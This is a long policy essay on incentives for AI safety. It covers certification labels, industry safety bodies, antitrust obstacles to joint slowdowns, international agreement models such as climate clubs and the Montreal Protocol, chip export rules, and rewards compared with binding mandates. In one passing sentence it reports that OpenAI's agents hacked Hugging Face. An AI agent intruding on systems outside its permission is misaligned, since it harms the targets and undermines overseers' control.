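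The government could reverse this by letting a developer keep the label if it promptly reports an incident and fixes the problem, and removing the label for several years if the developer hides the incident. The label would then make reporting worth $4 million more to the developer than silence. After a very serious incident, the government should still suspend the label while it investigates, since customers may be relying on the label. An office that doesn't recruit members should make that decision and publish its reasons.

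A medal for a specific achievement avoids much of this problem. If a developer wins one for inventing a useful test and one of its models later causes an accident, the test is still useful, and the government doesn't have to defend the developer's other work.

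## Benefits reserved for members of industry safety bodies

Companies can also create labels themselves by forming an industry body, and members usually get more than the label. They may share incident data, fund research together or agree on common tests. Economists call such benefits club goods because members share them and can exclude outsiders. James Buchanan, the American economist who worked out the theory in 1965, used a swimming pool as an example. Because an industry body can exclude companies that don't contribute, it can use these benefits as a selective incentive.

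### Why a club has to check its members

Suppose six developers form a club and promise to run the $100 million safety program from the earlier example. The club's label is worth $100 million to each member if all six keep the promise, and proportionally less if some don't. If nobody checks, a developer that drops the program saves $70 million and loses only about $17 million, a sixth of the label's value to it. The other five members lose another $83 million between them. Every member has the same reason to drop the program, so the label ends up worthless. Each would have been $30 million better off if all six had kept the promise.

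If the club inspects its members and expels those that break the promise, a developer keeps the program because dropping it would mean losing the label's full $100 million value.

A club with weak requirements also attracts careless developers, which gain most from a label they don't have to earn because customers would otherwise trust them less. A demanding club may fail to attract the developers that most need inspecting. If its required program would cost a developer $150 million, membership worth $100 million won't persuade that developer to join.

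A government could get that developer to join by making membership worth $50 million more, for example by giving members an advantage in bidding for contracts. But if the club doesn't check its members, the government would be rewarding them for commitments they may not keep.

Some benefits should be available to nonmembers too. If a safety body withheld warnings about a dangerous flaw from nonmembers, membership would be more valuable, but everyone would be less safe. It makes more sense to reserve labels, joint research and government privileges for members.

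### The nuclear operators' institute

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies inspects each plant, and the institute grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives learn one another's at a closed annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them to help set premiums. Confidentiality lets engineers speak frankly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the institute is too lenient.

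Embarrassment and premiums did not always get owners to fix their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes the institute's long, unsuccessful effort to improve the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The institute had known about the problems for years, but the owner took its criticism much more seriously after the regulator closed the plant.

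The regulator also made the institute's approval more valuable in 1985, when it accepted the institute's accreditation of training programs instead of writing its own detailed rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, which limited how much the regulator could delegate.

Reactors became much more reliable. In 2010 the institute's chief executive, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon spill that a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and by then usually had none. The institute probably contributed to this improvement, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period.

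Frontier AI developers would find this model harder to copy because they compete with each other for customers and researchers. Most utilities had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they could show each other how to run reactors better without losing customers.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members of the main trade association had to commit to codes on pollution, accidents and other subjects. They assessed their own progress, with no outside verification and no real penalty for falling short.

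Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic releases from thousands of facilities between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility's releases, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, as the theory of weak clubs predicts. Members then improved more slowly than nonmembers.

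Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) examined more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample fell by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. Perhaps being known as members reduced the pressure on them to improve.

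The same two economists got a very different result for accidents, estimating in a companion paper that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of one at members' plants by 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, so managers have a strong private reason to use advice on preventing one. But most of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbors. If AI clubs work the same way, they will do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer than harms that fall mostly on other people.

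From 2005 the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems and published more data on members' performance. Both studies of pollution end before that change, so their results apply to the unverified program. Certification is a clear improvement on self-assessment, but companies hire the auditors, and the auditors check whether a company has procedures for managing pollution, not whether its pollution is low.

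### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest equivalent in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. At its launch, the Forum said members must develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint work. In 2025, members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern.

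These duties are much lighter than the nuclear institute's. The Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and it does not appear to have published a procedure for expelling one. OpenAI was still a member after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, is not a member, and neither is any start-up.

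Nonmembers mostly miss out on information. Some of it concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to share information that could help detect such copying. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Nonmembers therefore seem to miss fairly little, and the threat of expulsion would not persuade a developer to spend $70 million.

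Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers a more valuable benefit. It gave about 40 companies early access to the Mythos model so they could find and fix security flaws. ProMarket warned that courts might treat the arrangement as an illegal joint refusal to deal with outsiders, who can't secure their own systems as quickly. Any safety club faces some version of this problem, because the benefits members would least want to lose are also the ones that give them the largest advantage over competitors.

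### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

Permission to coordinate could be worth more to developers than anything the Forum now offers. Suppose three extra months of safety testing would cost a developer $70 million if it waited alone, because customers would move to its rivals, but only $10 million if its rivals waited too. Permission to wait together would then be worth $60 million to that developer. The government would pay nothing, but customers would have to wait for better models.

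Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could easily fall into that category. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

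A losing company pays triple damages. In the example above, a 10% chance of losing a case over $200 million in harm would cost the developer $60 million on average, which cancels the gain from coordinating.

The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. If each developer decides on its own, there is no agreement, but any of them can resume work at any time. A formal contract between them carries the most risk. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend, although one developer's failed test could still stop another's work. Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. In its early years, Responsible Care had commitments but no outside verification or real penalties, so developers who leave those out to reduce their legal risk may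 end up with a club that doesn't work.

Fear of antitrust law may also limit more ordinary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already available to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased models out of such tests. But commercial secrecy alone would explain this, and companies have an obvious reason to blame the law.

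### The 2026 requests for antitrust relief

Anthropic's chief executive made the most prominent request for an antitrust waiver. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei requested a narrow waiver for this step. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

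Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan, but OpenAI said it did not need a waiver. It had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Wright reported that President Trump rejected the essay's argument. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

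Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected that the companies were also lobbying for new regulations. He said these would protect established developers from new competitors, while an antitrust exemption would let those same developers cooperate with each other. "All of my alarm bells go off," he said, stressing that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, accused the companies of seeking a cartel.

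Three days after Ferguson spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Whatever the court decides, other developers may conclude that they should not ask in public whether a safety agreement is legal.

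### The case for a narrow exemption

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would protect some of this cooperation. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, theft of models by foreign adversaries and loss of human ability to oversee or shut down AI. Companies could share information and help one another to reduce these risks, and could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing models.

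To use the protection, a company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. Before any joint delay, it would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the danger. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) says that price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, and lists Google among the bill's supporters. At one point in 2026, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

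The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the unnamed experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but saw value in guidance from regulators. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

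Guidance can be quicker to issue and easier to correct, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states. It would not have prevented September's lawsuit, for example. Just Security points to cybersecurity, where regulators announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not block the sharing of information about threats, and Congress still passed a law the following year to give companies more certainty. (The article's authors helped develop the AI proposal.)

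The case for an exemption is strongest for sharing technical information about threats. Developers can warn one another about a flaw without discussing prices or release dates, and the public benefits even if the developers' motives are selfish. Joint delays deserve more suspicion, because rivals that slow down together also save money on chips and feel less pressure to improve their products. They could collect the $60 million in the example and do no extra testing.

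A safer exemption would give each delay an end date and require outside evaluators to confirm that the developers had used the time for safety work. The evaluators would also need enforcement power behind them. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work only because the government can impose serious penalties. The Peach Bottom case supports his point. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that included embedded evaluators and limits on pace, and noted that a White House accord had encouraged similar steps on evaluators. Felstead thinks that a law requiring developers to stop at set danger thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

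The July bill would protect any company that met its conditions, so it would not give developers a new reason to join the Forum. Congress could instead reserve the protection for members of an approved safety body. Expulsion would then be a serious threat, but established developers would also gain power over which start-ups could cooperate with them, the danger that Ferguson described. To limit that power, the government would have to approve the body's standards, open membership to any developer that met them, and let rejected or expelled companies appeal to someone outside the industry.

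## Incentives for states

A safety agreement between governments has the same free-rider problem as one between developers, because reducing the risk from AI in one country protects people everywhere. Governments are harder to reward than companies, because no authority above them can tax them to fund the reward, inspect them without their consent or punish them for cheating.

### How states differ from firms

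| | A firm | A state |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the reward and enforces the terms | A government, with taxes and courts | Other states, each of which would rather leave it to someone else |
| What it wants | Mostly profit | Income, security and status |
| Whom its leaders answer to | Owners and lenders | Voters or a ruling party, the military and major industries |
| Whether it accepts inspection | The law can require it | Only if it agrees |
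| How it can leave | By giving up the market | By withdrawing from the treaty |

Domestic politics can keep a country out of an agreement that its own diplomats helped write. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. American negotiators still helped design the Kyoto Protocol, which set no such limits, and the United States never ratified it. A country that does join a treaty can sometimes leave it easily. North Korea quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

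Size matters more for states than for firms. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, considers a country that cares only about its own income and so will pay to prevent only the damage that falls on itself. A country with a share θ of world output will choose a carbon price of θγ, where γ is the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Ten equal countries would each set a tenth of the price that is best for the world. With countries' real sizes, the average price is about 12% of that level.

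The same reasoning applies to AI if harm falls on countries roughly in proportion to their output. Suppose strict testing and security would cost a country $10 billion a year and prevent $60 billion of expected harm worldwide. A country that would suffer a quarter of the harm gains $15 billion and should act without a reward. A country that would suffer 5% of it gains only $3 billion, so its incentive gap is $7 billion.

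### The climate club

Nordhaus proposed that countries form a club whose members all adopt a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton. Members would charge the same small tariff on everything they import from nonmembers. A tax on only the carbon in imports would do less to attract members. It would miss most emissions from American coal plants, a major source, since the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

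The table shows his example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries, with a $25 carbon price. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total with no tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
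| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

Without a tariff, the United States does $8.2 billion better by staying out of the club, but with one it does $44.1 billion better by joining. Most of the advantage of joining is the $36.7 billion it gains by charging tariffs on countries still outside, and that gain would disappear once they joined. In a nearly complete club, the main reason to stay is to avoid the tariff. Nordhaus estimates that a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside, not much more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving.

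He then simulated 15 regions choosing whether to join at four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% to 3% brought in essentially every region. At $50, a 5% tariff captured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. An AI agreement that demands very expensive safety measures could fail in the same way.

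These results assume that nonmembers don't retaliate with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country that refuses to join the club might not accept that change either. Hagen and Schneider, in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, found that when outsiders can retaliate, tariffs help only if the club is already large and includes both Europe and the United States. Their earlier paper, *Boon or Bane?*, found that retaliation breaks up a club below a certain size, and every country returns to acting alone. Even a club that grows can lose a lot of income from the disruption to trade.

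A climate club can also tolerate a few holdouts, because the members' cuts still reduce warming. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best club would have a $110 carbon price and a 50% tariff, and would leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. But an AI club that left out one country with a reckless frontier developer might reduce the risk very little. Nordhaus did not model catastrophic thresholds, and notes that they would raise different problems for designing an agreement.

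### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined penalties for outsiders with rewards for members. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later could not sell the chemicals to those countries either. These trade restrictions later covered some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

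The trade limits did not persuade China and India, which expected their own demand for refrigerators to grow and thought rich countries should pay for a problem they had caused. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund, financed by the rich countries, that was meant to close the incentive gap by calculating and paying the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The initial budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty.

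The Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem than an AI agreement would. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. The United States, the most powerful member, therefore needed no reward. Chemical companies could also develop affordable substitutes. Because the fund, the trade limits and the substitutes all arrived within a few years of each other, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

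Other countries could also detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI is harder to monitor from abroad, because satellites can spot a large data center but can't show whether its chips are running a safety test or training a dangerous model.

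### Civilian nuclear help and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, promises countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections and runs a technical assistance program. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) traces the agency to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

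The weakness of this bargain is that some of the help is also useful for building a bomb. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, used data on the agency's projects since 1972 to test whether its help made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were significantly more likely to do so. The finding applies only to fuel-cycle help, and much of the agency's other work supports medicine and farming. There could also be a selection effect, since a government that already wanted a bomb would have more reason to ask for this help.

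Other researchers are less worried. Hymans (2011) studied Yugoslavia under Tito and argued that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that energy programs provide technology useful for weapons, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. It attributes these effects largely to governments that feared proliferation and acted to prevent it. On this view, civilian nuclear help is reasonably safe because suppliers watch how countries use it and can cut it off.

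### What states could offer for AI safety

The possible rewards differ in how easily a supplier can withdraw them and how much danger they add. Advanced chips are more like help with the nuclear fuel cycle than a tariff exemption, because a country can use them to train the AI systems the agreement is meant to control.

| Reward | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How it could increase risk |
|---|---|---|
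| Advanced chips | Only future deliveries and support | The country trains more dangerous models |
| Use of a model on the supplier's servers | Yes, immediately | Misuse, which the supplier can monitor |
| A copy of the model | No | Theft, or removal of safeguards |
| Safety research | Not after publication | Some methods also improve capability |
| Help with testing | Yes, but tests then get worse | Testers learn how to produce dangerous results |
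| A share of economic gains | Only future payments | The money pays for more chips |

The reward with the best combination of features is access to a model on the supplier's servers, though a government may not want to depend on a service that a foreign country can turn off. Chips would be a safer reward if the supplier delivered them in batches, each after a successful inspection. Safety research and help with testing should mostly go to everyone, for the same reason that industry bodies should share warnings with nonmembers.

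The reward also has to allow for imperfect inspections. With the 90% and 40% pass rates from the earlier examples, access would have to be worth $14 billion a year to close the $7 billion gap.

Sharing economic gains is also difficult because a new majority can overturn an agreed split. Nordhaus gives an example in which three countries split a gain of 300 equally and any two can form a majority. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another pair can overturn that deal. A fixed formula, such as payments for each country's extra costs, would leave less to dispute.

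A country that refuses to sell chips also loses the sales, which gives its own companies a reason to lobby against the restriction. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, a small tariff makes the countries that charge it richer.

### Chip access under US rules

That lobbying helped end the most ambitious plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, industry and US allies protested, and the Trump administration announced four months after the rule's release that it would not enforce it. A country that had spent money to qualify for better access would have gained nothing.

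A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, formally removed most of the old one. It requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Qualifying American companies are exempt. The rule also requires a license for chips anywhere in the world that will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to keep customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

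The conditions therefore cover who uses the chips but not how safely they use them. A Malaysian company would need a license even if it tested every model thoroughly, while an American company with a data center in Malaysia could be exempt without testing anything. The conditions may reduce some risks by keeping chips from a rival, but they give Malaysia no reason to adopt better safety practices.

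The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. In November ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Singapore was among them, but the new license requirement covered it within days, so signing evidently did not secure easier access to chips.

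### The network of AI institutes and the Manchester Compact

A network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide to good practice in testing AI, completed in July 2026. Members get regular contact with other testers and a say in the methods, but anyone can read the guide. Public access is good for safety, though it means the guide gives no country a reason to earn membership.

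Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The announcement attaches no safety condition to this offer.

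Other governments have called for cooperation without offering a reward for it. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). November's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

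None of these offers depends on how carefully a country develops, tests or controls its AI. Britain could make part of its own offer conditional on such care and still give every country basic help. For example, it could share its testing methods with every government but reserve joint tests of unreleased models for countries that require their developers to report incidents.

### Countries that depend on foreign technology

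Rewards would probably work best on countries that want advanced AI but can't make the chips or models themselves. If a new group of data centers is worth $20 billion a year to such a country, conditional access could cover the $14 billion reward in the example.

But few of these countries have frontier developers, so their cooperation would reduce risk mainly by protecting models in their data centers and by giving developers fewer places to avoid regulation. That could matter a lot, but mainly if the United States or Europe adopts strict rules.

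The reward also loses value if another supplier offers similar technology without conditions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right, the United States has time to use chips as a reward. But he was defending the administration's chip policy, and a country that mainly wants to run existing models may find a weaker chip good enough.

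### Whether a reward could move the United States or China

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain's plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Other countries have little to offer either. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. They could in principle set conditions on American access, but both rely on the United States for their security and are unlikely to try.

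Access to American chips could in principle persuade China to contribute to AI safety, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a license is the H200, and Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for it as China builds its own chip industry. A better chip might be more tempting, since the H200 is second-tier, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power to train the systems that raise safety concerns.

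Security is the larger obstacle. Suppose a government would pay $5 trillion to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive military lead, and believes that strict safety rules would raise the chance of that lead by 2 percentage points. The rules then cost it $100 billion in expected security losses, far more than another country is likely to pay it to adopt them. President Trump told other leaders in November that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

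Most of that $100 billion cost disappears if the rival adopts the same rules at the same time. Each country is then rewarded by the other's restraint, so no payment is needed. Nordhaus's analysis gives this some support. He found that large agreements without penalties collapse, but that two countries can form a stable one because each is worse off if it quits and the other stops cooperating. The United States produces about 26% of world output and China about 17%. If harm is proportional to output, acting together would raise their efforts from about 26% and 17% of the level that is best for the world to about 43% each. That would be a large improvement, but still well short of what the world needs.

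In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In November, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that American developers still had to keep their lead over China.

These agreements are evidence that the two rivals can cooperate without an outside reward when they give up little by doing so. A limit on training more powerful models would require them to give up far more, and the more either side could gain by cheating, the more tempted it would be. Each would need to inspect the other's data centers closely enough to detect a secret training run, but both would worry that inspectors were stealing their technology. Until they solve that problem, neither can be sure that the other is holding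 back in return.

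## Incentives alone compared with binding requirements

A government can order developers in its own territory to make their AI safer, but it can't order another state to do so. A developer can turn down a reward, but not a mandate, which is a binding legal requirement backed by penalties.

### The case for rewards alone

Arbel makes the fullest argument for starting with rewards, and his first reason is political. In April 2026 he saw little support in Washington for mandates, because officials think of AI as a race with China and the industry attacks even light rules as European-style burdens. A senator can vote for a tax credit without restricting an American company.

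He also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Rewards could pay for better tests and methods first. Practices that spread this way could later become the "reasonable care" that courts expect in negligence cases, which would put pressure on developers that never took a reward.

His third argument concerns culture: Arbel thinks rewards would strengthen the safety-minded staff inside each developer. This matters because regulators can't watch every engineer, so safety depends partly on what people do when nobody is checking. He cites the nuclear operators' institute, which taught safety norms before regulators codified them, and Volvo, which made its seat belt standard nine years before US law required belts in new cars. Finally, he considers rewards cheap and compatible with any later law, so the government would lose little by trying them.

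The political argument for incentives is weaker than it looks, because Congress left the proposed safety credit out of its 2025 budget law, while California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding rules for frontier developers. The nuclear example is also weak support for using incentives alone, because federal regulators were licensing reactors long before the institute existed. Arbel counts it as an advantage that tax credits and purchasing preferences don't slow development, but some safety work does slow it, such as holding back a model until its tests are finished.

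The argument about learning is better, at least for research grants and prizes. But a reward for passing an audit needs a standard, just as a mandate does. A bad standard does more damage in a mandate because it binds even developers that have a better method. Still, if a standard is too unreliable to require, the government should also hesitate to pay $70 million to everyone who meets it.

### When the least careful developer declines

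Arbel accepts that rewards alone "may not ensure that all market participants adopt high safety standards." How much this matters depends on who declines.

Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the $100 million safety program would leave each of them $70 million worse off, as in the earlier example. A third developer has a 3% chance, and the program would leave it $150 million worse off because it would have to delay more releases. The program would cut each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.1%.

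| Policy | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Cost to the government | Net cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | None | None |
| $70 million reward, which two accept | 3.2% | $140 million | None |
| $150 million reward, which all accept | 0.3% | $450 million | None (two gain $80 million each) |
| Mandate, which all obey | 0.3% | Enforcement | $290 million |

With the smaller reward, two of the three developers take part, but about two thirds of the risk remains, nearly all of it from the third developer. If a catastrophe would do $50 billion in damage, bringing in the third developer would prevent about $1.4 billion in expected harm a year. The larger reward would therefore be worth paying if there were no other way to get that developer to take part. But the larger reward costs the government another $310 million, and $160 million of that goes to the two developers that would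 have accepted the smaller one.

The third developer might turn down even $150 million. It may think the danger is exaggerated, or expect to earn billions by releasing its model first. These beliefs also make a developer more likely to be careless, so those that decline will probably be riskier than average.

A mandate needs good enforcement to do better than incentives alone. If careful developers pass the audit 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, the third developer will comply only if failing costs it at least $300 million (150 ÷ 0.5). A start-up might not have that much, but a regulator can also forbid the release of a model, which works even on a developer with no money.

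### When rules work better than lawsuits or taxes

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between lawsuits and regulation depends on four factors. Liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about their own risks, and when checking every company in advance would be expensive, since courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, and when victims are unlikely to sue successfully, for example because the harm is spread across many people or hard to trace.

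AI catastrophes meet both conditions that favor regulation, but developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability. Shavell thought the two tools often work best together, with rules setting a minimum and liability giving companies a reason to exceed it. In a companion paper the same year, he showed that this minimum should be lower than if rules were the only tool.

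Governments can use rewards, like regulation, before any harm occurs, and neither depends on the developer's ability to pay damages. Both also have the weakness that officials have to judge whether the developer's work is good enough.

A tax on harm can fail even though it would lead the developer to weigh the risk itself. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) explains why with a model in which a single developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited group first. The developer is more optimistic than the public about how much harm the system will do to people who aren't using it, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

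For example, suppose a release would earn a developer $100 million. The public expects it to cause $150 million in harm, but the developer expects only $60 million. If the government charges for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $60 million and goes ahead. A regulator that knew the developer's estimate could charge two and a half times the actual damage, so that the developer expected to pay $150 million, but the developer has no reason to reveal its estimate.

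The government could instead charge a fixed $150 million before release, based on its own estimate. In the model, this tax can correct the developer's final decision whether to release the system, but may lead the developer to test the system on too many people first.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule gets the best result. The regulator first either approves the system immediately or requires a test and decides how large the test must be. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The developer's private beliefs no longer matter, because the regulator makes both decisions.

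This is a good argument for giving someone outside the company the final say, although the model makes the regulator's job look easy. The model uses the public's beliefs as the measure of what is best, so a badly informed regulator isn't a problem in it. It also assumes that withdrawing a system stops the harm, which isn't true if anyone can download the system's files or if a catastrophe happens during the test.

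### How the threat of a law changes a voluntary agreement

A government can also get developers to act by threatening to pass a law. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998) modeled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A company compares the cost of an agreement, *v*, with the cost of the law, *L*, multiplied by λ, the chance that the law will pass. It accepts the agreement when

*v* ≤ λ*L*

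If a law would cost a developer $70 million and has a 50% chance of passing, the developer will accept an agreement that costs it up to $35 million. If the chance is 10%, it will accept an agreement that costs it at most $7 million.

A weak threat of legislation also makes the government easier to satisfy. If a law would bring everyone else $470 million in benefits but has only a 10% chance of passing, waiting for it is worth $47 million on average, so an agreement worth $50 million looks better. Segerson and Miceli found that voluntary agreements can leave the environment better or worse protected, depending partly on the strength of the threat and on which side has more bargaining power. A government can use subsidies instead of a threat, but they cost public money. When there are several developers, each may also hope that the others' promises will be enough to prevent a law.

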